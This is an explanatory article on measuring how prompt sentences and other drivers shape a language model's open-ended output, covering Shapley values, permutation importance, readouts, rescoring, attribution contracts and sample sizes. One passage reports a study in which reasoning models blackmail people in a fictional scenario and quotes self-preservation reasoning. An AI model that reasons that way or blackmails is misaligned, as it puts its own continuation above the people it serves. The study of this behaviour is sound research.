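# Measuring What Drives a Language Model's Open-Ended Behavior When No Answer Is Correct

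## Importance measures and where they use the correct answer

An importance measure quantifies how much a model's behavior depends on some part of its input. Statisticians developed the best-known ones for models that predict a single quantity, such as how many bicycles people in a city will rent tomorrow. The actual number of rentals is the correct answer, and comparing the prediction with it shows how accurate the model was. Many importance measures rely on this comparison. For example, an analyst scrambles one input, such as the temperature, and records how much worse the predictions become.

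Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often used for tasks where no such count exists. They write advice, essays, summaries and conversation, none of which has a correct answer. To test whether one sentence in a prompt (the text that the model receives) changed the advice, someone can still delete the sentence and run the model again. But deciding what to compare is hard, because they can't measure a drop in accuracy.

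A *driver* is anything that an analyst can change to see whether the model's behavior changes, such as a sentence in the prompt, an instruction, a training document, or an activation (a number that the network computes internally). *Importance* is any number that measures how much the behavior depends on a driver. *Reliance* is a narrower term for the performance lost when someone removes or scrambles the driver, and computing it in its original form requires correct answers. The older literature deals mostly with one kind of driver, the input variable, or *feature*.

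### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe generation as two steps. The model first computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and everything generated so far. The program that runs the model then draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the program draws a token that marks the end. For example, after "The best way to learn the piano is", the token "to" might have probability 0.5, "by" 0.2 and "with" 0.1, and thousands of other tokens would share the rest.

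Because every step involves a draw, the same prompt gives different responses. A different token early on changes the probabilities for everything after it, so two responses that diverge at the fifth word may recommend different things. Users can reduce the variation with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output often still varies on the online services through which most people use these models.

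LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of the remaining variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Engineers can remove this variation by rewriting the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects the result, whereas the variation from sampling is intentional.

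### Importance by removal

Most importance measures remove something and measure what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published methods, many of which looked unrelated, differ only in how they remove a feature, which model behavior they observe, and how they summarize each feature's influence in one number. Any option for one of these three choices can be combined with any option for the others.

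Most models need a value for every input, so an analyst who removes a feature from a trained model has to fill the gap. The analyst can use zero or another default value, or draw values from the rest of the data and average the resulting predictions. A more careful version draws only values that are plausible given the remaining features, so that a record of a snowy day does not receive a temperature of 30 degrees. The analyst can instead train a new model without the feature, but Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) object in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that comparing two separately trained models does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

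Let $x$ be an input with $d$ features, let $D$ be the full set of features, and let $S$ be a subset of $D$. Let $F(x_S)$ be the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are available and the rest have been removed by whichever method the analyst has chosen. The behavior being studied is a function $u(S)$ that gives one real number for each subset, such as the prediction itself or its error.

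That leaves the summary. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, far too many to report one by one. The simplest summary is *leave-one-out*, which compares the full input with the input that lacks feature $i$:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, looks at what feature $i$ adds to every subset of the other features:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big)$$

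Equivalently, the importance of feature $i$ is the average increase in $u$ when $i$ is added, over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

An example with two features shows the difference. Suppose $u$ is a model's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The estimate is 0.40 with no information, 0.60 with income alone, 0.50 with job history alone, and 0.90 with both.

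Leave-one-out gives income a score of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and job history a score of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. These add up to 0.70, although the estimate rose by only 0.50 in total. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two orders in which they can arrive. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so it scores 0.30. Job history adds 0.10 or 0.30, so it scores 0.20. These scores add up to 0.50. The two methods differ because the features interact, together adding 0.20 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Leave-one-out includes that extra 0.20 in both scores, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between them.

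Redundancy has the opposite effect on leave-one-out scores. If income alone and job history alone would each bring the estimate to 0.90, and both together also give 0.90, removing either one leaves the estimate unchanged. Both therefore score zero, and an incautious reader would conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value of each is 0.25. A prompt that states the same instruction twice can produce this pattern.

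The Shapley value is the only summary that satisfies four fairness conditions. The scores must sum to the total change, features with identical contributions must get identical scores, a feature that never contributes must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two behaviors must equal the sum of the scores for each behavior. For a prompt of 20 sentences, leave-one-out needs 20 reduced prompts, while an exact Shapley value needs all 1,048,576 subsets, so in practice people estimate it from a random sample. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both take $u$ as given, so they depend on a correct answer only if $u$ is defined using one.

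### Permutation importance and model reliance

The measure that made the correct answer central is *permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, a kind of model that combines many decision trees. The analyst runs the model on a set of test cases and records the average loss, meaning the penalty for the gap between prediction and truth. Next the analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each case receives some other case's value for that feature, and records the loss again. The importance is the increase:

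$$\text{importance}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\tilde{X}_j$ is the shuffled feature, and $X_{-j}$ is all the other features. In the bicycle-rental example from LMU Munich's *Interpretable Machine Learning* lecture slides, shuffling the year raised the model's mean absolute error by 816.

Fisher and colleagues gave the idea a general form and named it *model reliance*. They split the features into the part of interest, $X_1$, and the rest, $X_2$, and imagine two cases, $a$ and $b$, drawn independently from the same population. The ordinary loss uses one intact case. The "switched" loss takes the answer and the other features from case $b$ but $X_1$ from case $a$:

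$$e_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\{f, (Y, X_1, X_2)\} \qquad e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\{f, (Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\}$$

Model reliance is the ratio $e_{\text{switch}} / e_{\text{orig}}$. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the loss stays the same. The value can also be below 1, for instance when a model predicts higher outcomes from a feature that is associated with lower ones, so scrambling the feature reduces the loss.

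Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$ in place of the ratio. The two can rank models differently. If scrambling takes one model's loss from 0.02 to 0.06 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the first has the higher ratio (3 against 2) and the second has the larger difference (0.20 against 0.04).

In both versions, both expectations include the label, $Y$, so without it there is no loss to compute, before or after the switch. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their subject as how much models rely on variables *to achieve accuracy*. They contrast it with earlier work by Datta and colleagues, who measured how much permuting some of the inputs changes a model's predictions, whether or not the loss changes.

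Importance scores can also be hard to interpret even when the correct answer is known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the target $Y$ and the feature $X_1$ are independent random numbers with variance 1, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model predicts $X_1 - X_2$. On real data the prediction is always 0 and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks its match with $X_2$, so the error becomes the sum of three independent variances, which is 3. Permutation importance is therefore 2, even though $X_1$ is unrelated to the target and never changes a prediction on real data. If the analyst instead replaces $X_1$ only with values compatible with $X_2$, $X_1$ keeps its original value and its importance is 0. Both calculations use the same model and loss, so the difference comes entirely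 from how the feature is removed.

### With the label and without it

The framework of Covert and colleagues contains several options for $u$, some of them similar to Datta's alternative. Three matter most for text because they show what can and can't be measured when there is no correct answer. In the table, $\ell$ is a loss function and $y$ is the correct answer for the input $x$. The minus signs make $u$ larger for more informative sets of features.

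| Behavior the analyst watches | $u(S)$ | Question it addresses | Needs the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction | $F(x_S)$ | Which features push the output up or down? | No |
| Loss against the label | $-\ell(F(x_S), y)$ | Which features make the output more correct? | Yes |
| Loss against the full output | $-\ell(F(x_S), F(x))$ | Which features does it take to reproduce what the model gives with everything present? | No |

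Suppose a house is worth 100 (in thousands), and a model predicts 130 with all its features and 110 without the feature "has a pool". A leave-one-out score subtracts the result without the feature from the result with it. If the result is the prediction, the pool scores 130 − 110 = +20, so it pushes the estimate up. If the result is the negative squared error against the label, the pool scores −900 − (−100) = −800, because it makes the estimate much worse. If the error is instead measured against the model's full output, the pool scores 0 − (−400) = +400, so the output depends on the pool a good deal. All three scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them, labeled "importance", can't infer the others.

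If the loss compares each output with the full output and is zero when the two match, as with squared error, the full input always scores zero and every reduced input scores zero or less. Leave-one-out scores therefore can't be negative. They show how far the output moved, but not whether it moved up or down, or for better or worse.

Measures without labels are common in the field, not a workaround adopted for language models. The catalogue of Covert and colleagues has 29 rows, counting variants of a method separately. The behavior is the prediction in 16 rows and a loss against the model's own output in three, while the other ten involve the true label. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) keeps the distinction, defining one function for a feature's effect on the variance of the predictions, which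 uses no label, and another for its effect on the expected loss.

However, an analyst can still use the correct answer without noticing. A classifier produces one probability per class, but an importance method needs a single number, so the analyst must pick one. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) notes that people typically pick the probability of the true class when they know it, and otherwise the highest predicted probability. Only the second choice works without the correct answer.

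Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, built a case in which the two kinds of measure disagree completely. They generated 20 random features and an unrelated random target, then trained a model on a small sample. The model overfitted, basing its predictions on coincidences in the training data. Permutation importance on new test data rated all 20 features irrelevant, since none of them helped the model predict the target. SHAP, which computes Shapley values for the predictions themselves, showed which features the model was using. Molnar and colleagues recommend permutation importance for finding out what helps a model generalize, but call it misleading for finding out what its predictions depend on. For advice and essays, the second question is usually the relevant one, so the lack of a correct answer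 is less of a problem than it first seems, although the measure then can't show whether a driver's influence was good.

### When accuracy stands still and the answers move

Noise features and an overfitted model are an extreme case, but the same disagreement also arises when newly right and newly wrong answers cancel out. Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. Scrambling one feature flips 100 of its answers, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Its error rate stays at 20%, so permutation importance is 0 and model reliance is 1, the value for no reliance, even though a tenth of its answers changed.

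With more than two possible answers there is a further way to miss a change. Let $a$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong, $b$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $c$ the share that go from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Then

$$\text{fall in accuracy} = a - b \qquad \text{share of answers changed} = a + b + c$$

Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of answers that change, but it can stay the same even when many answers change. Unchanged outputs are therefore stronger evidence of "no effect" than unchanged accuracy.

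Current language models show this cancellation on a large scale. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and compared each model's chance of answering each question correctly with and without the filler. For OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, overall accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points. The average change per question, ignoring its sign, was 4.3 points, and accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points overall, but the average change per question, again ignoring sign, was 11.3 points. The affected questions differed between models, and on MMLU-Pro the changes in one model had on average no correlation with the changes in another.

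Even these figures understate how much the answers changed. Zhang and colleagues scored every response as correct or incorrect, so a switch from one wrong answer to another would not have counted as a change. In the notation above, their per-question measure includes $a$ and $b$ but not $c$.

Stable outputs are not necessarily good ones. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examined how often models change their answer (the flip rate) when someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question. Across its test settings, more accurate models had lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). But if a model keeps choosing the same wrong option on a question, its answer never flips, so the flip rate alone cannot distinguish that question from one the model reliably gets right.

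### What open-ended text adds

The calculations so far have assumed that the output is a price, a probability or a choice from a short list, and that it is fixed for a given input. Neither assumption holds for free text, which is open-ended and can vary between runs on the same input.

Every formula above requires $u(S)$ to be a real number, because each subtracts one value of $u$ from another. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, restrict their analysis to models that output a single number. They consider this no real restriction, since analysts typically compute importance scores for one number anyway, such as the probability of a given class. But an essay doesn't come with such a number, and subtracting one essay from another is meaningless. The analyst has to either supply a *readout*, a rule that turns a response into a number, or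 use a number that the model provides, such as the probability it gives to one fixed response.

The choice of readout can determine the result. Suppose deleting a sentence from a prompt leaves the length of the advice unchanged but removes the suggestion to see a lawyer. The sentence has no importance if the readout is length, but a great deal if the readout is whether the suggestion appears. Using a loss against the full output still requires a choice, because someone has to define how to measure the difference between two outputs.

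The other assumption fails because a language model samples its responses. Suppose a model answers yes to a yes-or-no opinion question 70% of the time. Two responses to the same prompt then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If an analyst collects one response with a sentence in the prompt and one without it, over many such prompts, about 42% of the answers will flip even if the sentence has no effect. The 10% in the classifier example was informative only because that classifier always gave the same answer for the same input.

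Zhang and colleagues had the same problem, because taking the absolute value of each change makes random increases and decreases both look like instability. They sampled each question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, using each of ten filler texts twice. To estimate how much instability chance alone would produce, they repeatedly drew mock "with" and "without" groups from only the no-filler responses, computed the same measure on them, and averaged the results. They subtracted this average from the observed value to get the 4.3 points for gpt-4.1.

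Their responses could be reduced to correct or incorrect, so many of them matched. Two long essays on the same prompt will almost never match word for word, so a count of changed responses would be close to 100% for any driver, including one that has no effect. A measure for free text should therefore compare two distributions of responses, one for each version of the prompt, and treat each response as a single draw from its distribution.

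## Turning a written response into a number

The simplest way to compare two distributions of responses is to turn every response into a number and compare the averages. A *condition* is one of the versions under comparison, such as the prompt with or without a given sentence. Let $Y(1)$ be a response that the model writes with the driver present, $Y(0)$ a response that it writes without the driver, and $g$ the readout. The *effect* of the driver is the difference between the two averages:

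$$\theta(g) = \mathbb{E}[g(Y(1))] - \mathbb{E}[g(Y(0))]$$

Each average covers every response the model might write in that condition, weighted by its probability. If $g$ is 1 for a response that suggests seeing a lawyer and 0 for any other response, the effect is the change in the share of responses that suggest seeing one.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, use the same formula for outcomes such as texts and images. Their running example is a hospital that gives doctors an AI tool for drafting clinical notes and wants to know how the notes change. The hospital can score every note for formality and compare the average scores of notes written with and without the tool. But doctors may use the tool more for some kinds of visit than for others, so notes written with it can differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. Experiments on language models mostly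 avoid this problem, because the analyst decides when the driver is present and can run an identical prompt hundreds of times with it and without it.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether to quit a job and start a business. Every answer is either blunt encouragement ("Quit. You'll regret it if you don't."), courteous encouragement ("That sounds like a promising plan, and I'd go ahead."), or discouragement. The user may also say they favor quitting, or add a polite greeting. The table gives invented probabilities for each kind of answer.

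| Kind of answer | Plain question | With the user's opinion | With a polite greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt encouragement | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Courteous encouragement | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Discouragement | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One possible readout is 1 for encouragement of either kind and 0 for discouragement. Its average is 0.50 for the plain question and 0.80 with the opinion, so the opinion has an effect of 0.30. The average with the greeting is also 0.50, so the greeting has no effect on this readout. Another possible readout is 1 for blunt encouragement and 0 for everything else. On this second readout, the opinion has an effect of 0.20 and the greeting has an effect of −0.25, so the greeting is the stronger driver.

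Let $p_1(k)$ and $p_0(k)$ be the probabilities of answer kind $k$ with and without the driver. For any readout that depends only on the kind of answer,

$$\theta(g) = \sum_k g(k)\,\big[p_1(k) - p_0(k)\big]$$

The differences in brackets are the same for every readout. In the order of the table, they are +0.20, +0.10 and −0.30 for the opinion, and −0.25, +0.25 and 0 for the greeting. Each difference is multiplied by the value the readout gives that kind of answer. When two kinds of answer have the same value, their differences add together, which is how the greeting's −0.25 and +0.25 can cancel. An effect of zero means only that the average readout stayed the same. The responses may still have changed a lot, just as accuracy can stay the same while many answers change.

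### The readout fixes what the effect is about

Political scientists faced this problem with open-ended survey answers. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, call $g$ the *codebook function*, after the manuals that tell human coders how to sort documents into categories. They argue that the choice of $g$ defines the quantity that an experiment estimates, so two researchers who apply different codebooks to the same texts are estimating different things. They compare this to a job-training program, which a researcher could judge by employment, wages, social connections or mental well-being. A program that doesn't affect wages may still have helped people in other ways.

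Egami, Fong and colleagues wrote in the 2018 preprint of *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that "there is no single correct *g*", because the right codebook depends on the research question. But they listed four properties of a useful codebook. Readers should be able to understand what it measures, and it should bear on a question that someone cares about. Its label should match the texts it picks out, which they call fidelity. Applying it should also be feasible with the people, computers and documents available.

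Egami and colleagues note a tension between a label's importance and its fidelity. For example, an analyst could count exclamation marks and call the result "enthusiasm". The finding would sound more important than one about punctuation, but many enthusiastic responses contain no exclamation marks. The label would surprise a reader who looked at the responses, and Egami and colleagues suggest thinking of low fidelity as this kind of surprise.

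Fidelity can also fail when someone reuses a readout in a new setting. A codebook for detecting right-wing populism in newspaper editorials might use affection for Donald Trump as a marker in the United States and distaste for the European Union in Britain. A score of 0.9 then means something different in each country. Egami and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether an effect has the same sign in both places rather than comparing its size. The same caution seems sensible when comparing a driver's effects in two languages, or in two models with very different writing styles.

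#### Keeping the choice apart from the estimate

Researchers rarely know the best codebook in advance, so they usually read some of the texts first. This creates a problem if they then estimate the effect on those same texts. Egami and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary experiment on four people. Persons 1 and 2 write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. Suppose the researcher treats two people at random and creates one category for each topic that turns up. Treating persons 1 and 2 produces two categories, morals and immigration, while treating persons 1 and 3 produces all four. Because the random assignment changes what the researcher measures, there is no single quantity that repeated experiments would estimate correctly on average.

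The other danger is overfitting, which here means finding a pattern that exists only in one sample. Suppose an analyst reads responses from both conditions and considers 20 unrelated features, such as length or mentions of savings, none of which the driver affects. If the analyst tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The analyst may not notice the problem, since reading the responses and picking the feature that seems to differ has much the same result as running all 20 tests.

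Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the texts at random. The researcher uses one half to develop the codebook, revising it as often as needed, and then applies the final version to the other half once. They did this in a survey about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. Some respondents read that he had earlier served prison time for a violent crime, others read that he had never been in prison, and all of them explained what the government should do. When the researchers applied their codebook to the second half of the answers, they saw that some of its labels were wrong. Correcting the labels would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the survey again with 1,094 new respondents. In the new data, reading about the violent crime made respondents write more about deportation and maximum punishment.

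Splitting a survey's answers leaves only half of them for each step. This is much less of a problem with a language model, since the analyst can develop the readout on one batch of responses and then generate a new batch for the estimate. If the conclusion is supposed to hold for many prompts, the new batch should also use new prompts, because the readout may suit only the prompts used to develop it. Separate batches matter even more when an algorithm searches for the readout with the largest effect, as Wibisono and Wang propose. However, using separate batches does not correct a readout that mislabels responses more often in one condition than in the other.

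### Rescoring and regenerating

The definition above assumes *regenerating*, in which the model writes new responses in each condition. This measures how a driver changes what the model writes. The alternative is *rescoring*, in which the analyst keeps one response fixed and computes the probability the model assigns to it in each condition. This measures how strongly the driver supports that particular response.

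*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rescoring, which measures how much the log-probability of a stored response changes when selected prompt tokens are replaced with an end-of-text marker. It then divides that change among the replaced tokens. A token gets a positive score if it makes the response more likely and a negative score if it makes the response less likely.

Rescoring avoids the noise that comes from drawing new responses. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a fixed answer for this reason, so that any change in the probabilities must come from the intervention. But the analyst has to choose the response in advance, and a different choice can give a different result. In the job-advice example, suppose that each kind of answer has only one possible wording. An analyst who rescored the blunt encouragement would find that the greeting cuts its probability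 from 0.30 to 0.05, while one who rescored the discouragement would find its probability unchanged at 0.50 and might conclude that the greeting has no effect.

A response's probability can also change without changing what users see. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes replaying the same recorded reasoning and answer under two prompts, and notes that an influence on the answer's score doesn't have to change which answer the model gives. For instance, if the probability of a response falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the model will still give it nine times out of ten.

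Rescoring is also limited in practice because it requires the model's probabilities. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that most high-performing models are available only through closed services. An analyst who receives only text from such a service has to regenerate or, as they do, train a substitute model.

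In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue for regenerating. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, in a fictional scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. They collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence in a chain, they kept everything before it and had the model write 100 new continuations from that point. A judge model, a language model that labels responses, decided whether each continuation ended in blackmail.

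The new continuations showed that a model often repeated a removed sentence's idea a few sentences later, which a fixed text would have hidden. Macar and colleagues therefore also computed the effect using only continuations in which the idea never came back. By this measure, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. This comparison isolates the effect less well than a simple deletion, because continuations in which an idea never returns may also differ in other ways.

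Macar and colleagues found that the effect of an inserted sentence also depends on its source. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had effects close to zero. Sentences that the same model had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A small effect from a handwritten driver may therefore reflect its wording more than the idea it expresses.

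### Nguyen's Attribution Contract

Rescoring and regenerating differ in what the analyst allows to change, and there are further choices of this kind. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an importance score for generated text has no fixed meaning until the analyst has stated five things. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as the log-probability of a token.
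- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed during the calculation.
- **Output:** the text to explain, which may be one token or a whole response.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example one token at a time from left to right.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive a share of the importance.

People rarely need to state these explicitly for a classifier, because it has one input and one output. In a language model, each token of the response is first an output and then an input for every later token. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model a great deal in predicting "noir", because they show that an adjective should come next. But if someone wants to know which English word accounts for the meaning of "noir", the answer should be "black".

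The table lists Nguyen's three settings for models that write from left to right. The last row applies the same scheme to regenerating, which Nguyen mentions only as a different contract.

| Setting | Score | What stays fixed | Eligible features | What the importance scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log-probability of one token | Nothing | Prompt and earlier response tokens | What helped the model predict this token |
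| Prompt-conditioned | Log-probability of one token | Earlier response tokens | Prompt | What in the prompt mattered for this token, given the response so far |
| Span-level | Log-probability of the whole response | The whole response | Prompt | What in the prompt supports this response |
| Regenerating | Average readout | Nothing in the response | Prompt | What in the prompt changes the responses that the model writes |

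#### The test on 120 questions

Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset to test how much these choices matter. The model gave answers of up to 16 tokens. For each answer token, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to compute how important each input token was. This method starts from an input of zeros, gradually changes it into the real input, and adds up each input token's contribution to the change in the model's score along the way.

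In the local next-token setting, the answer's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total importance, measured by absolute value. The user's question received 25%, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that mark where each part of the conversation begins and ends. Much of this went to a marker at the very start, which tends to receive high importance in these calculations even though it has no content.

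These shares describe what helped the model predict each next token, and they may describe it well. For 91% of the tokens Nguyen studied, removing the highest-ranked tokens lowered the score faster than removing tokens in random order. But the shares don't show where the earlier tokens of the answer came from, and the model wrote those tokens in response to the prompt. Nguyen calls it the *self-attribution fallacy* to conclude from the shares that the model relied on its own words more than on the question, and that the prompt did not matter much.

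An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the user's opinion raises the probability that an answer opens with "Go" from 30% to 80%. After "Go", the model continues with "for it" 90% of the time, with or without the opinion. An analysis of the words "for it" would attribute them to "Go" and not at all to the opinion. Yet the opinion, acting entirely through the word "Go", raises the share of answers that open with "Go for it" from 27% to 72%.

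Nguyen also repeated the analysis with the earlier response tokens fixed, so that only the prompt could receive importance. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as their totals. The rank correlation between the two analyses was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same. Fixing the earlier tokens still misses the opinion's influence in the "Go for it" example. "Go" stays in place whether or not the opinion is there, so the opinion scores zero for the words "for it". To measure that influence, the analyst has to score the whole phrase or let the model write new answers.

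The choice of score made a similar difference. Nguyen explained the same tokens using their probability and then using the log of that probability. Both scores rank the model's candidate tokens the same way, but the two resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.47.

These figures come from short factual answers, one attribution method and mainly one small model. An essay contains many more earlier tokens than a 16-token answer, so its shares could be quite different. But the distinction between the settings doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

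### How many responses it takes

An analyst who regenerates sees only a sample of what the model might write, so the measured effect will differ somewhat from the true one. The *standard error* gives the typical size of this difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for language models. For a yes/no readout with true rates $p_1$ and $p_0$ and $n$ independent responses per condition, the standard error of the effect is

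$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With both rates near 50% and 100 responses per condition, each term is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (0.14) in each direction. If the measured effect is 0.30, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44, so there clearly is an effect. If it is 0.10, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, which is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

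In the job-advice example, the user's opinion has an effect of 0.30 on encouragement and 0.10 on courteous encouragement. An experiment with 100 responses per condition would almost certainly detect the first effect and probably miss the second. The analyst might then report that the opinion has no effect on courteous encouragement, even though its share of all answers rises from 20% to 30%.

Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many responses. Miller gives a formula for planning the sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect $\delta$ at the 5% significance level on a single prompt, it becomes

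$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

With rates near 50%, an effect of 0.30 requires about 44 responses per condition, and an effect of 0.10 requires about 390.

The standard-error formula becomes unreliable when samples are small or rates are close to 0 or 1. If none of 20 responses mentions a lawyer, it gives a standard error of zero, wrongly implying certainty that the model never mentions one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many datasets with known true rates. Even with 100 data points, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate, they recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still works when rates are near 0 or 1. For 0 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 0.16.

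#### More responses or more prompts

All of this concerns a single prompt, but the analyst usually wants to know what a driver does across many prompts, and its effect may vary between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise caused by drawing different answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Generating more answers per question reduces only the first kind.

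Suppose a driver's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.20, the readout is near 50% throughout, and the analyst collects 1,000 responses per condition. If they all come from one prompt, the standard error for the effect on prompts in general is about 0.20, nearly all of it due to the choice of prompt. It falls to 0.036 with 50 prompts and 20 responses to each, and to 0.023 with 1,000 prompts and one response to each. Spreading responses over more prompts gives a more precise average, but an analyst who also wants to know which prompts are affected needs several responses to each one.

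Miller warns against treating several answers to one question as independent observations. In the design with 50 prompts, doing so would give a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.036. The correct standard error comes from computing the effect separately for each prompt and measuring how much those 50 effects vary. Comparing the conditions within each prompt also removes differences unrelated to the driver, such as some questions attracting more encouragement than others.

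Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise, unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest. If a model answers an opinion question with the single token "yes" or "no", at temperature 0 it always gives the more probable one. A driver that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.45 to 0.55 then appears to have an effect of 1, and a driver that raises it from 0.55 to 0.95 appears to have no effect. For one-token answers, the analyst can use the probability of "yes" directly, which removes the sampling noise without distorting the effect. This isn't possible for essays and advice, so the analyst has to generate enough responses.

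Even a correct standard error of this kind covers only the sampling of responses and prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also counted the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

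## Shifts in the probability of a fixed response

Rescoring keeps the response fixed, so it has no sampling noise. It gives the *log-probability shift*, the change in the response's log probability when a driver changes.

### Computing the shift

Let $r$ be a response with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, let $c$ be the original prompt, and let $c'$ be the changed one. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

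$$\log p(r \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid c, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

The summed shift and the per-token shift are

$$\Delta(r) = \log p(r \mid c) - \log p(r \mid c') \qquad \bar{\Delta}(r) = \frac{\Delta(r)}{T}$$

A positive shift means that the change made the response less likely.

To compute the shift, the analyst gives the model the original prompt followed by the stored response. In one pass, without generating any new text, the model produces probabilities for the next token at every position. For each token in the response, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability, then adds up the logarithms. The analyst repeats this with the changed prompt and takes the difference between the two totals.

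Suppose the response is "See a lawyer", and the change is to delete a sentence about a contract dispute from the prompt.

| Token | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| lawyer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Whole response | 0.18 | 0.0225 | 2.08 |

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A drop of 0.69 nats means the probability halved, and a drop of 2.3 nats means it fell to a tenth. Here the probability of the response fell to an eighth, which is a drop of 2.08 nats in total and 0.69 per token.

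### Captum

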